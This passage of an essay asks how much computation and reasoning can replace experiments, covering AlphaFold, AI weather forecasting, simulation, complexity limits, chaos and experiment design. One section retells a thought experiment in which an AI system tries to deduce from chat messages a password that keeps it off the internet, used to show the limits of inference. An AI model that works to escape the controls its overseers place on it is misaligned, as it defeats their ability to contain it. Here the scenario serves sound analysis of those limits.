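Some of these experiments contradicted experts' expectations. Many thought that helium bubbles would make old plutonium swell and weaken, but the laboratories have not observed this, and in 2006 they estimated that most plutonium cores would last at least 85 years. Predictions for the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser built partly to study fusion, were too optimistic. The best computer simulations of the time suggested that it could ignite a fuel capsule, but it had not done so by 2016. Reis and colleagues explain that small imperfections in the capsule and uneven laser light disturbed the fuel far more than researchers had first realized. The facility did not achieve ignition until December 2022.

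Officials have certified US nuclear weapons every year, and in 2015 they said they understood the weapons better than in the testing era, according to Physics Today's *Program to characterize US nuclear stockpile declared a success* (2015). Nobody has exploded a weapon to check, so the programme is good evidence that simulation and partial experiments can satisfy experts, but weaker evidence that the experts are right. President Trump ordered new tests in October 2025, but by March 2026 officials had not decided what the tests would involve, according to The Straits Times' *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests*.

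### The shapes of proteins

AlphaFold brought a much larger gain. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can find the shape by scattering X-rays from a crystal of the protein, or by freezing the protein and imaging it with electrons, but this can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids, often within minutes.

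DeepMind tested AlphaFold in CASP, a contest to predict protein shapes that experimenters have worked out but not yet published. AlphaFold's typical error in the position of a protein's main chain was about one ångström, roughly the width of an atom. The next best method's error was nearly three times as large. By 2022 DeepMind and its partners had published more than 200 million predicted shapes, whereas experimenters had determined roughly 200,000 in half a century. A biologist can now look up a likely shape for almost any known protein.

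AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape using patterns it learned from some 170,000 structures that experimenters had deposited in a public archive since the 1970s, rather than by simulating the physics of folding. It also compares the protein's sequence with related sequences from other organisms, since two positions that tend to mutate together probably touch. DeepMind would have had no data to train it on without decades of laboratory work and cheap DNA sequencing.

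Biologists still run experiments where details matter. AlphaFold 2 gives a confidence estimate with each prediction, but its predictions are less reliable for flexible proteins, the effects of a single mutation, and proteins that change shape when they bind to something. AlphaFold 3 (2024) added predictions of how proteins fit together with DNA and small molecules such as drugs. Predicting a shape is only an early step towards a medicine, and most of the testing comes later.

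### Weather forecasts

Weather services have used computers to solve the equations of atmospheric motion since the 1950s. AI models that need less computing power are now replacing this calculation. These models are surrogates that learn from past weather instead of solving the equations. *AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson, 2025) explains that they learn by stepping the atmosphere forward from one recorded state to the next.

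The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put its first AI model into service in February 2025, alongside its physics model. ECMWF (2025) reported that the AI model outperformed the physics model on many measures, by up to 20 percent, and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. In July 2025 ECMWF added an AI ensemble, a set of 51 slightly different forecasts whose spread indicates how uncertain the weather is. ECMWF says the ensemble runs more than ten times faster than the physics-based system. *AICON* (2026) describes the AI model that Germany's weather service runs operationally.

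These savings came after decades of measurement. *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind's GraphCast learned from global weather records for 1979 to 2017 and then from ECMWF's records for 2016 to 2021. ECMWF reconstructed the older records, using a physics model to combine scattered observations into a complete picture of the atmosphere. Every new forecast also needs an accurate picture of the current weather, which leading AI models still get from the traditional physics-based process, according to *HealDA* (2026). Researchers are trying to remove this step, though forecasts would still need observations. AIFS-DOP, a June 2026 system cited in *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), forecasts from observations alone.

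Record-breaking weather is a harder test, because a model that learns from past weather might fail when conditions are more extreme than any in its training data. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) found that ECMWF's physics model predicted records much more often than AI models that issue a single forecast. Part of the reason is that these AI models are trained to forecast the middle of the range of possible outcomes, so if there is a 10 percent chance of record heat, they will forecast something cooler.

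Ensembles avoid this problem because some of their forecasts can predict the record. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) found that AI ensembles beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on extreme heat in every region and at every forecast range it examined, including for records. *Beyond the record* (2026) found a similar result for most of the variables it examined. So a model that learns from data can predict local conditions that have not occurred before. The records in *Beyond the record* are local, however, and a temperature that breaks the record in one place may be ordinary in another. Predicting them is easier than predicting a state unlike any the atmosphere has been in.

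### Practising in a simulated world

Robots and self-driving cars can practise in simulation, which is faster and safer than practising on real objects and roads. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand this way to manipulate a Rubik's Cube, using the equivalent of about 13,000 years of practice. Because OpenAI did not have a perfect model of the hand, it kept varying the simulated cube's size, the friction and other conditions, so that the real hand would be one more variation. But the hand solved the hardest scrambles only about 20 percent of the time, and an ordinary program chose which faces to turn.

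The journalist Timothy B. Lee discusses the hand in Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*. A reader, Isaac King, had argued that because the physical world follows rules, as chess does, an AI could simulate it and train on the results, much as AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. Lee answers that chess on a computer is the real game, but designing a good rocket in a simulator is a different and probably easier problem than designing a real one.

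Lee expects a gap between simulation and reality, partly because people need real-world data to build and check a simulator. The self-driving company Waymo said in 2021 that its software had driven 20 billion miles in simulation and 20 million on real roads. Lee argues that the real miles made the simulated ones useful, because Waymo could compare its simulated drivers and sensors with actual ones. The simulator still could not reproduce a police officer directing traffic, since that would require a model of the officer's thinking.

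Designers also leave failures they don't know about out of their simulators. A rocket may fail because fuel sloshes in its tank, because somebody ordered a part that can't withstand the heat, or because the launch checklist lacks a step. Engineers who knew enough about such a problem to simulate it could usually avoid it. Those who overlooked it when designing the rocket will probably overlook it when building the simulator.

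Lee's account of Waymo is now out of date. He wrote that its cars had far fewer crashes than human drivers but did not carry passengers on freeways and did not seem superhuman overall. In November 2025, Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. By September 2025, its cars had driven about 127 million miles without a human driver, and the company estimated that they had about 90 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had in the same places.

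This weakens the suggestion that practice in an imperfect simulator leaves a system stuck near human level, but not the claim about data. Waymo's real mileage grew more than sixfold over the same period, and nobody outside the company can say how much of the improvement came from simulation and how much from real driving. Unforeseen situations also still cause trouble. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped in the road. Waymo said the cars could handle dark lights but sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff, and so many requests came at once that the replies were late. A simulation of one car at one dark junction would not have revealed this delay.

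The rocket argument is strongest against a simulator that contains only the failures its designers thought of. A simulator that calculates from physical laws can reveal others. If it treats the fuel as a liquid, the simulated fuel will slosh even if nobody anticipated it. It will miss the problem only if the designers saved computing time by treating the fuel as a solid weight, and more efficient algorithms would let them simplify less. However, simulating fluid flow can't reveal that someone ordered the wrong part.

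Aircraft provide some evidence of how much simulation misses. Kraft reports that flight tests of a new military aircraft uncovered ten structural flaws on average, even after extensive simulation and ground tests. Fixing such flaws could cost as much as $1 billion and take a year or more. The major defects found late were usually where two large subsystems met, for example where the airflow loaded the structure unexpectedly. Better simulations that combine the subsystems might catch some of these defects. The figures are from 2010, so the average number of flaws may have fallen since.

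In the discussion on Understanding AI, a reader who appears to be King accepted that even a superintelligence would need outside data for its simulations, but expected it to run more accurate and efficient simulations than people do. He thought he and Lee disagreed mainly about how large the improvement would be.

### What the successes have in common

Knowing the physical laws has helped less than one might expect. Engineers have known the equations of airflow since the nineteenth century, but solving them in full for a whole aircraft takes too much computation. Kraft notes that doubling the resolution of a three-dimensional flow takes about 16 times the computing power. Engineers therefore approximate the turbulence and need measurements to check the approximation. AlphaFold and the AI weather models succeeded without solving the underlying physical equations.

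Every success here drew on plentiful data, except perhaps the robot hand, which needed little because its task was narrow and OpenAI could vary the unknown quantities in its simulation. The data do not always have to be real-world measurements. Skala, the neural network that improves calculations of how electrons behave, learned mostly from other calculations, but only because chemists already had methods accurate enough to serve as a reference. An AI working in a field with neither good data nor an accurate theory would have to arrange experiments before it could build a reliable simulator.

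Where the data existed, computation mostly replaced tests early in a project, when designers compare many options and can tolerate some errors. The tests that are left come mainly at the end, when designers are looking for whatever they missed. How much testing remains depends largely on how much harm a mistake would do. A biologist who relies on a wrong protein shape may lose a few months' work, so many biologists skip measuring the shape. Forecasters learn within days, at no extra expense, whether a weather forecast was wrong. An undiscovered flaw in an airliner can kill hundreds of people, so manufacturers still have to flight-test the aircraft before they can sell it.

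## What can no amount of intelligence calculate?

Better methods can reduce the computation some problems need by a factor of thousands, but other problems will stay out of reach however intelligent the reasoner is. A calculation may need more steps than any computer can perform. Small errors in the starting measurements may grow until they make the answer useless, or the available data may not contain the answer. People who argue about AI often treat these obstacles as one, although a way around one may be useless against another.

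### Problems with no fast general method

Suppose a salesman wants the shortest round trip through a set of cities. For 20 cities there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible routes. For 60 there are about 7 × 10⁷⁹, close to the number of atoms in the observable universe. Good methods avoid checking every route, but on the hardest maps, every known method guaranteed to find the shortest one takes time that grows faster than any fixed power of the number of cities.

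Computer scientists usually rate a method by its worst case, the input of each size that takes it longest. By this standard the salesman's problem is NP-hard, which means a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP. If they are right, even a superintelligence could not have a method guaranteed to solve every case quickly, as *10 quick takes about AGI* acknowledges.

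A proof that no fast method exists would bind every reasoner because it would cover all possible methods, including those nobody has thought of. The failure of clever people to find a fast method is much weaker evidence. In a puzzle called 3SAT, for example, one has to set n yes-or-no switches to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three switches. Many researchers used to assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the time needed grows exponentially with n. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) reported in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* that an OpenAI model refuted it in October 2026 with a method that takes roughly exp(n/√log n) steps.

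Hard cases remain infeasible even though the assumption about their hardness was refuted. With 1,000 switches, and ignoring constant factors, the number of steps falls from about e¹⁰⁰⁰ to about e³⁸⁰, or around 10¹⁶⁵, which is still far more than any real computer could carry out.

### Two exact limits

Matrix multiplication now has a proved limit, according to OpenAI. A matrix is a table of numbers, and both physical simulations and neural networks spend much of their time multiplying large ones. The obvious method takes about n³ operations for two n-by-n matrices. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes how people improved on it. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to share work among the entries of the answer, which lowered the exponent to about 2.81, and by 2024 others had reached about 2.371. The exponent could not go below 2, because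 the answer has n² entries, and many researchers expected 2 to be the true minimum.

In November 2026 OpenAI proved that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. The table gives the number of operations for matrices with a million rows and columns, ignoring constant factors.

| Method | Exponent | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious method | 3 | 10¹⁸ |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 7 × 10¹⁶ |
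| Best by 2024 | 2.371 | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| Best possible | 2.25 | 3.2 × 10¹³ |
| What many expected | 2 | 10¹² |

Even at this size, the new exponent cuts the work by a factor of only about five compared with the old one. People had already cut it by a factor of about 6,000 compared with the obvious method, and the proof rules out the further factor of 30 that an exponent of 2 would have brought. The practical gain is smaller still, because the methods with the lowest exponents have such large constant factors that working programs don't use them. Maier expects no change in practical computing.

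The proof works by contradiction. OpenAI showed that a method that beat 9/4 could be used to repeatedly shrink a network of small components that tests whether all the words in a list are different. OpenAI also proved separately that these networks have a minimum size, and the shrinking would take them below it, so no such method can exist. The argument doesn't depend on who finds the method or how, so it applies even to a superintelligence. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes an independent rebuild of the computer-checked proof, which passed under two separate checking programs.

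Proofs like this have been very rare. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that the bigger shock is that AI could prove any limit above 2, since he had never expected that to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. Or Zamir and Ryan Williams then noticed another limit in OpenAI's paper: the number of logic gates a circuit needs to spot duplicates in a list must grow slightly faster than the length of the list. Since the early 1970s, nobody had been able to prove more than proportional growth for general circuits and comparable problems, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*.

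On the same day, OpenAI settled how many operations the Fourier transform needs. This calculation breaks a signal into its frequencies, and MRI scanners, mobile phones and much scientific software rely on it. The standard method, which dates from 1965, takes about N log N operations for N samples. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) explains that the true minimum is about N√log N. OpenAI proved that no method can do better and that one can come as close to this minimum as one likes, apart from constant factors and tiny extra powers of the logarithm. When N is a million, log N is roughly 20 and its square root is roughly 4.5, so even a perfect program would cut the number of operations by a factor of only four or five.

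That figure includes only additions and multiplications by constants. A real program's running time depends mostly on moving data around in memory, which the theorem doesn't cover, so clever engineering might save more time than the better formula.

So there was not much left for a superintelligence to find in two of the most heavily used calculations in science. This is evidence against the idea that every familiar method has a vastly better replacement. But a limit on one operation doesn't necessarily apply to the whole problem a scientist wants to solve. The OpenAI proof concerns the exact product of any two matrices, but the matrices in many simulations are mostly zeros, which programs can skip. Scientists can also reformulate a problem so that it needs far fewer multiplications. The stochastic form of GW, for example, saved much more than a factor of five without multiplying matrices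 any faster. Nobody has proved a comparable limit on the computation needed to find a real material's band gap.

The limits also depend on the kind of computer. A quantum computer could in principle simulate molecules that ordinary computers cannot. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof that one broad class of quantum speedups does not exist, but Aaronson explains that the result does not affect quantum simulations of physics and chemistry.

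### Does hardness keep AI weak?

Some people conclude from computational hardness that a far more intelligent AI would achieve little more than people do. The writer Ramez Naam argued that the difficulty of real problems usually grows faster than their size. Chemists can buy trillions of times more computing for a dollar than in the 1950s, but simulating molecules is still hard. Naam applied the same reasoning to AI design. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind only about 1.41 (√2) times as intelligent as the team. The new mind would be about 70 percent as intelligent as the AI that designed it, so there would be no runaway growth.

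The calculation is flawed because it makes the AI start from nothing, when the AI could begin with its own design and improve it. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern makes a broader reply, disputing almost every step of Naam's argument. As Gwern reconstructs it, the argument is that the important problems are NP-hard or worse, so the best reasoner solves only slightly larger ones than its rivals and therefore gains only slightly more, which makes the long-run effect small.

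The objection to the first link is that few people need a perfect answer to every possible case, and approximations can come very close. By 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 of the world's cities that was at most 0.0474 percent longer than the shortest one, even though nobody knew the shortest. A delivery company would gain almost nothing from closing that gap. Researchers have also found the exact shortest route in some cases, with up to 85,900 cities.

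Protein folding also supports Gwern. Naam cited it as a problem that can be exponentially hard, but AlphaFold later predicted the shapes of most known proteins well enough to be useful. It could do this without solving the worst case because cells can't solve exponentially hard problems either. A protein that couldn't find its shape within a reasonable time would be of little use to a cell, so the proteins that evolution has kept are probably among the easier cases.

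But approximation can be hard as well. OpenAI's recent proof of the Unique Games Conjecture concerns long lists of simple equations, each of which fixes the difference between two unknowns. Even if some solution satisfies 99 percent of the equations, finding one that satisfies just 1 percent is NP-hard, so accepting a very poor answer doesn't help. The theorem is again about worst cases, though, and the equations in engineering may be far easier to solve. Whether a new problem will be hard in practice depends on its typical cases, and for many problems in physics and biology nobody has good theorems about those.

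Gwern also points out that theorists deliberately ignore constant factors. The number of steps may grow at the same rate for two reasoners while one runs programs a thousand times faster because it has specialised chips and careful code. Naam's calculation also holds computing power fixed, though a more capable system would probably acquire more of it. Extra computing power helps a lot when the number of steps grows slowly. But on an exponential problem where the steps double with every added element, a computer a million times faster can handle only 20 more elements.

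On the later links, Gwern argues that a small advantage on each task can have large effects, and that these can compound. Suppose one company's designs improve by 2 percent more than its rival's in every generation. After 50 generations, its product is 2.7 times as good as its rival's. Compounding requires each improvement to build on the last, which is common in software and chips, but a 2 percent better delivery route today does not make tomorrow's route any shorter.

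The dispute is partly about what complexity theory is for. Adams (2026) argues in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* that fears about superintelligence rest on an undefined word, and that hardness is a firmer basis for judging what AI can do. *10 quick takes about AGI* denies that complexity theory has anything practical to contribute. Both go too far. Hardness is a fair first guide, since sorting a list is easy in theory and in practice, and exact quantum simulation is hard in both. But it measures how much computation a problem takes in general, which is very different from how much a useful answer to one particular case will take.

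### Chaos

With chaos, the trouble lies in the measurements. In a chaotic system, two nearly identical starting points lead to very different outcomes, because the gap between them grows exponentially. An initial error e becomes e × exp(Lt) after time t, where L is the rate at which errors grow. A forecast stops being useful when the error reaches whatever the forecaster can tolerate, which happens at

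t = (1/L) ln(tolerance / initial error).

If errors double every day, L is ln 2, or about 0.69 per day. A forecaster whose initial error is a thousandth of the tolerable one can predict about ten days ahead. Measuring a million times more accurately adds ln(1,000,000)/0.69, or about 20 days. Each extra day requires measurements twice as accurate, and a faster computer or a perfect theory adds no time because the error is in the initial data. In the real atmosphere, better measurements add less time than the formula predicts, because small swirls of air change much faster than large storms and errors in measuring them double sooner.

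In a 2023 project for the research group AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson studied what this implies for advanced AI. One of their examples is pinball. Each time the ball bounces off a round bumper, uncertainty about its path grows roughly fivefold. Someone who knew the ball's position to within the width of an atom would lose track of it after about 12 bounces, because the uncertainty would have grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, to a couple of centimetres. No realistic instrument could follow the ball much further, and at still smaller scales quantum mechanics limits how precisely its position and speed can both be known. So in some games, and presumably some practical tasks, intelligence cannot improve prediction beyond a fixed point.

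Forecasts can still improve within that horizon. Weather models add their own errors to those in the measurements, and recent AI models have reduced the errors that come from modeling. Even one more day of warning may be worth a lot to a city in the path of a hurricane. Many averages also remain predictable despite chaos. Nobody can forecast whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer there than January. An engineer designing a roof needs to know how much snow may fall in a bad winter, but doesn't need to know the date.

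### Processes without shortcuts

The physicist Stephen Wolfram argues in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* that the world is full of "computational irreducibility", a limit on prediction that would hold even with perfect measurements. The only general way to find out what an irreducible process will do is to follow its rules step by step. Planetary motion is different over ordinary timescales, because an astronomer can calculate where Mars will be in ten years without working through every second in between.

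Irreducibility differs from chaos in that someone who knows the exact starting state and rules can still predict an irreducible process by running a copy of it on a faster machine. But for a large physical system, this usually requires more computing resources than are available. Even the sodium and chlorine atoms in one unit of table salt have more possible electron arrangements than a computer could store.

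Wolfram still sees a role for intelligence. On his account, every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets of reducibility", features simple enough to predict without simulating everything. Nobody can follow each molecule in a tank of gas, for instance, but a short formula gives the pressure. Wolfram regards progress in science and technology as the discovery of more of these pockets, and suggests that bigger brains might be able to hold more of them in mind at once.

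This is a good description of how a superintelligence might get past people without breaking any law of mathematics, but it is much less useful for predicting how far the superintelligence would get. Even if a system has infinitely many predictable features, the one an engineer cares about may not be among them. For example, an engineer can't predict where a crack will start in an engine from a simple law for its average temperature. Wolfram's view also rests on a general principle about computation, so it doesn't identify which practical problems are irreducible. The claim that a cell or an economy allows no shortcut is a guess about that system, and AlphaFold shows that such guesses can be wrong.

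### Facts that reasoning cannot supply

titotal, the computational physicist behind the band-gap example, has also described a problem in which the answer is missing from the data. An employee of an AI company spends a week chatting with a new system. The employee has also set a password of up to ten characters that keeps the system off the internet. Could the system work out the password from the chat alone, with a month of computing, and get it right on the first guess?

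The system can do better than chance. Ten lower-case letters alone allow about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ passwords, but people choose "Visthebest1" far more often than a random string. The system can start with lists of leaked passwords, then revise the probabilities as it learns about the employee from the chat, for example that they are a native English speaker. Each revision follows Bayes' rule, so a password becomes more probable if someone who uses it would be more likely than others to write those messages.

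To apply the rule exactly, the system needs the probability of each message for every possible password, which depends on the employee's brain. titotal imagines a drastically simplified brain of 100 billion neurons, each either on or off. Even if the system has the general pattern and only 1 percent of the neurons can differ from it, there are 2 to the power of a billion possibilities. The messages also depend on the weather, the employee's boss and whether a car alarm went off in the night. The system would have to approximate, and titotal expects it to estimate things like age and education well but quickly reach diminishing returns.

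So far this is a computing problem, and Gwern's reply applies because a rough model of a person may be good enough. A rough model would not help in titotal's final variation, where the system finds a note saying that the password is the name of the employee's first cat. A previous owner named the cat 20 years ago, before the family adopted it. Almost nothing in the chat depends on the name, so the messages are about equally likely whatever it was, and Bayes' rule barely changes the probabilities. The system can only guess a popular cat name, even with unlimited computing. Similarly, a password of ten random lower-case letters contains 47 bits of information, which reasoning cannot extract from a conversation that doesn't contain them.

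Engineers constantly run into missing facts. As titotal notes, an exact solution of the equations for silicon would not give the band gap of a particular lump unless one also knew its impurities, temperature and pressure. People on both sides of the debate can accept this and still disagree about how often important facts are missing. The published record holds far more than any person has read, and some facts that look missing may follow from others in it, but someone has to measure the rest.

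### Choosing what to predict

Another reply to these limits is that engineers rarely have to predict an arbitrary system, because they can choose what to build. Gwern gives the example of a warehouse robot that navigates worse than a person. The owner can paint lines or put barcodes on the floor instead of improving the robot's vision. The essay also cites a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann that people will predict stable processes and control unstable ones.

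This works well against hardness, since a designer can choose shapes and materials that are easy to calculate. It often works against chaos too. Heninger and Johnson observe that good pinball players try to keep the ball where its motion is predictable. Some fighter aircraft are unstable and would tumble within seconds if computers didn't measure and correct their motion many times a second. The horizon, t, only has to be longer than the time between corrections.

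Controlling a system requires knowing what a push will do and being able to push hard enough or often enough. A slight disturbance of the atmosphere would change next month's weather, but nobody could predict how. Von Neumann's remark is therefore too optimistic about large natural systems.

Careful design can also remove the need for some missing facts. Chip makers purify silicon until the remaining impurities hardly matter, then add the ones they want, so they don't have to predict how raw silicon would behave. But they learned which impurities matter, and how to remove them, by working with real silicon. A doctor has less freedom because a new drug has to work in the patient's existing body, with its own genes and history. An AI that could design around unpredictable parts would therefore find a new machine much easier to develop than a new medicine.

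## How many experiments can better reasoning save?

Someone has to measure whatever the published record lacks, but a better reasoner may need fewer experiments, by learning more from old results and choosing new tests more carefully.

### Kelly against thinkism

Kevin Kelly doubts that good reasoning would let technology advance faster than experiments allow. In *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog The Technium, he imagined that a machine smarter than any person appeared on the web in 2045, and asked what would happen the next day. His answer was "not much". Kelly argued that no intelligence could work out how cells age by reading all the scientific literature and thinking about it, because the literature doesn't contain enough data. Getting more data takes experiments, which Kelly expected to stay slow for two of the same reasons as Amodei. Processes in living cells take time, and physicists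 need colliders however clever they are. A simulated cell might run very fast, but biologists would still have to check it against real cells, which would work no faster than before.

This argument shows that experiments are necessary, but not how many. If each experiment takes a month and depends on the one before, a project that needs ten takes less than a year, and one that needs a thousand takes 83 years. Kelly hopes that AI will speed up discovery significantly, but he doesn't estimate how many experiments it would need to understand ageing.

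A reply, *Think Twice* (2013), argues that the number could be small because good reasoners need surprisingly little data. In one study, half of the participants recognised Napoleon in a portrait of only 6 by 7 pixels, or about 168 bits. But they already knew what Napoleon looked like. Picking one face out of a thousand familiar ones takes only about 10 bits, whereas nobody could draw an unfamiliar face accurately from those 42 pixels. The example shows that a little data can be enough when the reasoner already has the right answer on a list of candidates, but it is weaker evidence about ageing, where the right answer may not be on anyone's list.

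*Think Twice* makes a stronger reply to Kelly on the speed of experiments. Researchers can run them faster, run many at once, use less material and choose the most informative ones. Drug laboratories already have robots that test 1,536 compounds at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. Researchers may also need to learn less than Kelly assumes, since they would not have to understand the cell completely to develop a treatment that repaired the damage of ageing faster than it built up. *Think Twice* still accepts that people would need physical experiments to check their models.

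### Six ways to save an experiment

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a longer list in If Anyone Builds It's *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their book on the dangers of superhuman AI. They begin by conceding part of Kelly's point. Suppose a shopping trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to 72 minutes, and no vehicle could cut it below an hour. But they argue that research is more flexible than shopping, because extra thought can shorten the experimental part too. A reasoner could:

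- reread old data, which may already contain the answer;
- find a quicker test that is about as reliable;
- run many quick, unreliable tests in parallel;
- combine several tests in one experiment and untangle the results afterwards;
- build instruments that do each experiment faster;
- build something that works whichever hypothesis is true, and skip the test.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people already think more and experiment less when experiments are expensive. Software engineers try things constantly because a failed attempt does little harm. Engineers who build space probes think for years before a launch and include general-purpose instruments that they can use for experiments nobody has thought of yet. So an ordinary laboratory runs more experiments than the minimum it needs. The number depends partly on how much experiments cost compared with the scientists' time, and very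 cheap thinking would shift that balance.

A quick test is useful only if it predicts the result of the slower test it replaces, and somebody has to run the slower test to find out whether it does. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress them, but when researchers later ran a trial that counted deaths, patients on two of the drugs died more than twice as often as patients on a placebo.

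Running unreliable tests in parallel removes only some kinds of error. If the errors are independent, averaging 100 tests makes the typical error ten times smaller. But if all 100 test a drug on the same strain of mouse, and the drug works differently in people, the average will be as misleading as a single test.

Designing for several hypotheses works best when there are few of them and each is easy to provide for. In 1977 American engineers launched a test satellite for what became GPS. Relativity implied that its clock would run slightly fast in orbit, but some of the people involved doubted this, so the engineers built in an adjustment that they could switch on from the ground if the clock did run fast. They let it run for about 20 days, saw that it gained time almost exactly as predicted, and switched the adjustment on. A new drug, by contrast, might fail in hundreds of ways, and its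 designers can't build in an adjustment for each one.

### Relativity and the genome

Yudkowsky and Soares use general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, to show how much can be learned from old data. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory allows (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). In 1915 Einstein showed that his theory accounted for the difference. Scientists gave this result less weight than a successful new prediction, and many waited to accept the theory until 1919, when British astronomers photographed stars near the Sun during an eclipse and found that their light bent roughly as it required. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that careful thinkers could tell before then that Einstein was right. In their view, the rule that only new observations count is a crutch for people who adjust their theories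 to fit what they already know.

They have a good case about Mercury. According to Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), an article by a theoretical physicist, the theory produced the 43 arcseconds without being adjusted to fit. An earlier, incorrect version from 1913 gave only 18 arcseconds, and this mismatch with the old data was one of Einstein's reasons for abandoning it.

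The supplement's dates are less helpful to the argument. It gives the wait for a test on new data as eight years, but the final theory was less than four years old at the 1919 eclipse. The wait was eight years only if one counts from 1911, when Einstein first calculated the bending of starlight from a partial theory and got about half the correct amount. Astronomers set out to measure the bending at an eclipse in 1914, but the First World War stopped them. If they had succeeded, they would have found Einstein wrong. One of the best reasoners in history was therefore off by a factor of two on this problem until he had a better theory, which he checked against Mercury's orbit.

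The supplement adds that a civilisation with spaceflight could have tested relativity in under a day by comparing clocks on satellites. The test itself could be that quick, but rockets and atomic clocks took decades to develop. Similarly, the Mercury data came from generations of astronomers with telescopes. Einstein could reread existing results without running new experiments because other people had already done the earlier work.

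Old data settles a question when it contains a known anomaly that only one of the competing theories explains. Physicists trying to combine gravity with quantum mechanics have no such data. As Science 2.0 explains, no experimental evidence singles out string theory, loop quantum gravity or any of their rivals.

In biology, rereading papers can produce good hypotheses that no single experiment has pointed to. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some papers reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily, while others reported that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, which cuts off blood to the fingers, have unusually thick blood. Nobody had connected these findings until Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment. A small trial published in 1989 found that it helped some patients. Swanson found the idea by reading alone, though it took a trial to show that it worked.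 Kelly may still be right that reading alone cannot explain the whole body.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project, which set out to read all of a person's DNA, as an example of better instruments. They say people expected it to take 15 years and $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget, saving only 13 percent in time and 10 percent in money. These figures understate what ingenuity achieved, because the original plan already assumed that researchers would find much cheaper methods. Researchers produced most of the draft sequence quickly in 1999 and 2000, after faster machines arrived and a private company had begun to compete.

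The project also ran into a limit that better reasoning could not remove. When it finished in 2003, about 8 percent of the genome was still missing, largely because the machines read DNA in pieces too short to show how the missing parts, mostly long, nearly identical repeats, fit together. Researchers filled the gaps only in 2022, with machines that read much longer pieces.

### One faulty part among 1,024

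A puzzle shows how many tests good planning can save, and the limit on that saving. A factory has 1,024 parts, and exactly one is faulty. Each test takes a week and checks a group of parts, giving only a yes or no answer to whether the faulty part is among them.

| Plan | Tests needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One part at a time | up to 1,023 | up to 20 years |
| Halve the group each week | 10 | 10 weeks |
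| Test every part separately, all at once | 1,023 | 1 week |
| Ten overlapping groups, all at once | 10 | 1 week |

The familiar way to find one faulty part among 1,024 is by halving. Testing 512 parts together shows which half contains the faulty one, testing 256 from that half narrows it to a quarter, and so on. But each test has to wait for the result of the one before.

In the last plan, no test has to wait for the result of another. Each part gets a number from 0 to 1,023, written in binary as ten digits that are each 0 or 1. The first group contains every part whose first digit is 1, the second group contains every part whose second digit is 1, and so on. A yes from a group means the corresponding digit of the faulty part's number is 1, and a no means it is 0, so the ten answers together give the number. For example, part 5 is 0000000101, so if it were faulty, only the eighth and tenth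 groups would give a yes.

No plan can guarantee success with nine tests. Nine yes-or-no answers can form only 512 patterns, so some patterns would have to stand for more than one part, and even the best plan would find the faulty part only half the time. Yudkowsky states the same limit in *That Alien Message*, writing that one more bit of data cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. Better reasoning can cut the number of tests by a factor of about 100, but even a superintelligence could not cut it further.

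The minimum number of tests rises when tests are sometimes wrong. If each answer has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60 percent, and a single wrong answer identifies a working part as the faulty one. Repeating each test three times and taking the majority answer raises the chance to 93 percent but takes 30 tests. A better scheme could use fewer, but information theory shows that no scheme could come close to certainty with fewer than about 14.

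The saving also depends on knowing in advance that only one part is faulty. If two are, there are 523,776 possible pairs, and finding the right one takes at least 19 tests. If every part is as likely to be faulty as not, independently of the others, grouping saves nothing, and guaranteeing the full answer takes 1,024 tests. Similarly, when scientists have good reason to think that one gene out of thousands causes a disease, they can find it quickly with a clever design, but they need far more data when thousands of genes each contribute a little.

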